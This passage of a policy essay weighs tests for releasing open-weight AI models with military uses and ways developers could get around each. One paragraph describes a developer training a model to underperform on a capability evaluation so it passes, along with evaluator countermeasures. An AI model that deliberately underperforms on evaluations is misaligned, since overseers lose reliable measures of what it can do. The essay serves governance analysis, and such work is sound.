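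A and D are disputed under the capability test because the result depends on what the examiner measures. A test of military knowledge could rank a strong general model above B, as happened with GPT-5 and Salute-LLM. D is disputed because Gupta and Reddie include tools that substantially reduce the skill needed to cause harm, and a free autopilot does that for someone who wants to fly explosives into an airfield, as Ukraine's security service did. But their examples suggest they had more dangerous tools in mind, and it would be wrong to withhold a program that thousands of farmers and surveyors use.

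Under the provenance test, A passes if an official looks at who paid for it but fails if the official shares the concern about personal data. For C, the test would catch a detector trained on an army's images but miss an identical one trained on commercial images.

E is the hardest case for every test because experts disagree about the right answer. Hugging Face's experience supports publishing. Open models also trail the best closed ones by only a short time, which limits how long anyone can delay an attacker. But publishing immediately gives the skill to attackers who would never have found a substitute.

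### Who could apply a test before release?

At present, the developer usually decides alone. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that developers have no shared standards. Özcan and colleagues would divide the work among developers and funders, evaluators (including government AI safety institutes), and the governments that enforce the rules.

Developers have their own interests in the decision, which is a good reason not to leave it to them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* explains that a laboratory earns subscription income from keeping a model closed even when this adds no security. A laboratory can also gain users by publishing a model, while other people are harmed by its misuse. Each test therefore needs evidence that someone other than the developer can check, and it should be hard to pass by describing the same model differently.

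A developer can apply the design test before release from its own plans, training data and contracts. An outsider needs to see the same records, and the developer can write them to pass the test. It could name a civil customer, or describe a chatbot trained on army manuals as a tool for historians. A detector's purpose is harder to hide. Its developer could replace the label "T-72" with "class 3", but an examiner who ran pictures of tanks and tractors through it would soon find out what it had learned. The developer could still publish a general vehicle detector and, separately, a set of labelled tank pictures that somebody else could use to train it to recognise tanks.

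Nobody has direct evidence of a model's end use on the day of release. A government can apply the end-use test later, when an army buys a complete weapon and the government can test its behavior. Before release, a developer can get around the test just by leaving out the code that connects the model to a weapon. It hardly needs to mislead anyone, since somebody else can add the code.

The end-user test works only for a hosted model, where the company can check who its customers are. Even then, a hostile buyer may use an intermediary. Khawam's advice to apply controls at chokepoints fits this case.

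The provenance test depends on invoices, contracts and records of where data came from. Funders often have these, so a defence ministry can easily apply the test to work it has paid for. But the weights don't reveal who paid, and a company could do the work through a civil subsidiary or buy commercial satellite pictures. It could also have a general model write the military training text, as Ruiz and Sell did with Mixtral, so that none of the text came directly from an army.

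With enough access and time, an outside laboratory can apply the capability test before release, as British and American evaluators did with Kimi K3. Changing the model's name or stated purpose wouldn't affect its score, so this test is the hardest to pass by relabelling.

A developer could still lower its model's score by training it to do badly on the test's subject, knowing that users could restore the skill with a little fine-tuning. It could also publish a version just below the threshold and an improved one a month later. Evaluators can respond by fine-tuning the model before they test it and by repeating the test after each update. Gupta and Reddie also recommend benchmarks that change over time, which are harder to prepare for than a fixed set of questions. This work costs money, so small developers might need a public laboratory to do it for them.

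Scores also may not reflect differences in cost. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the price of running models through a long simulated cyberattack. At advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with little money might prefer a weaker model that they could run about seventy times for the price of one Opus run.

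The holder of a military layer has less reason to mislead anyone. An army that has tuned a model on its own reports usually wants to keep the model secret and can require this in the contract. A company without a military customer has no such reason for secrecy, so a rule that covered only the military layer would still need a way to judge detectors that private developers make on their own.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* proposes that a laboratory write a memorandum for each release decision. The laboratory would name the groups the decision affects, estimate how soon each could get a substitute, give its evidence, and state which events would reopen the decision, such as a new foreign model or a sharp fall in running costs. Outsiders could later compare the estimates with what happened, which would make exaggerated claims riskier for the laboratory. However, reopening a decision helps only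 if the laboratory has not yet published the weights.
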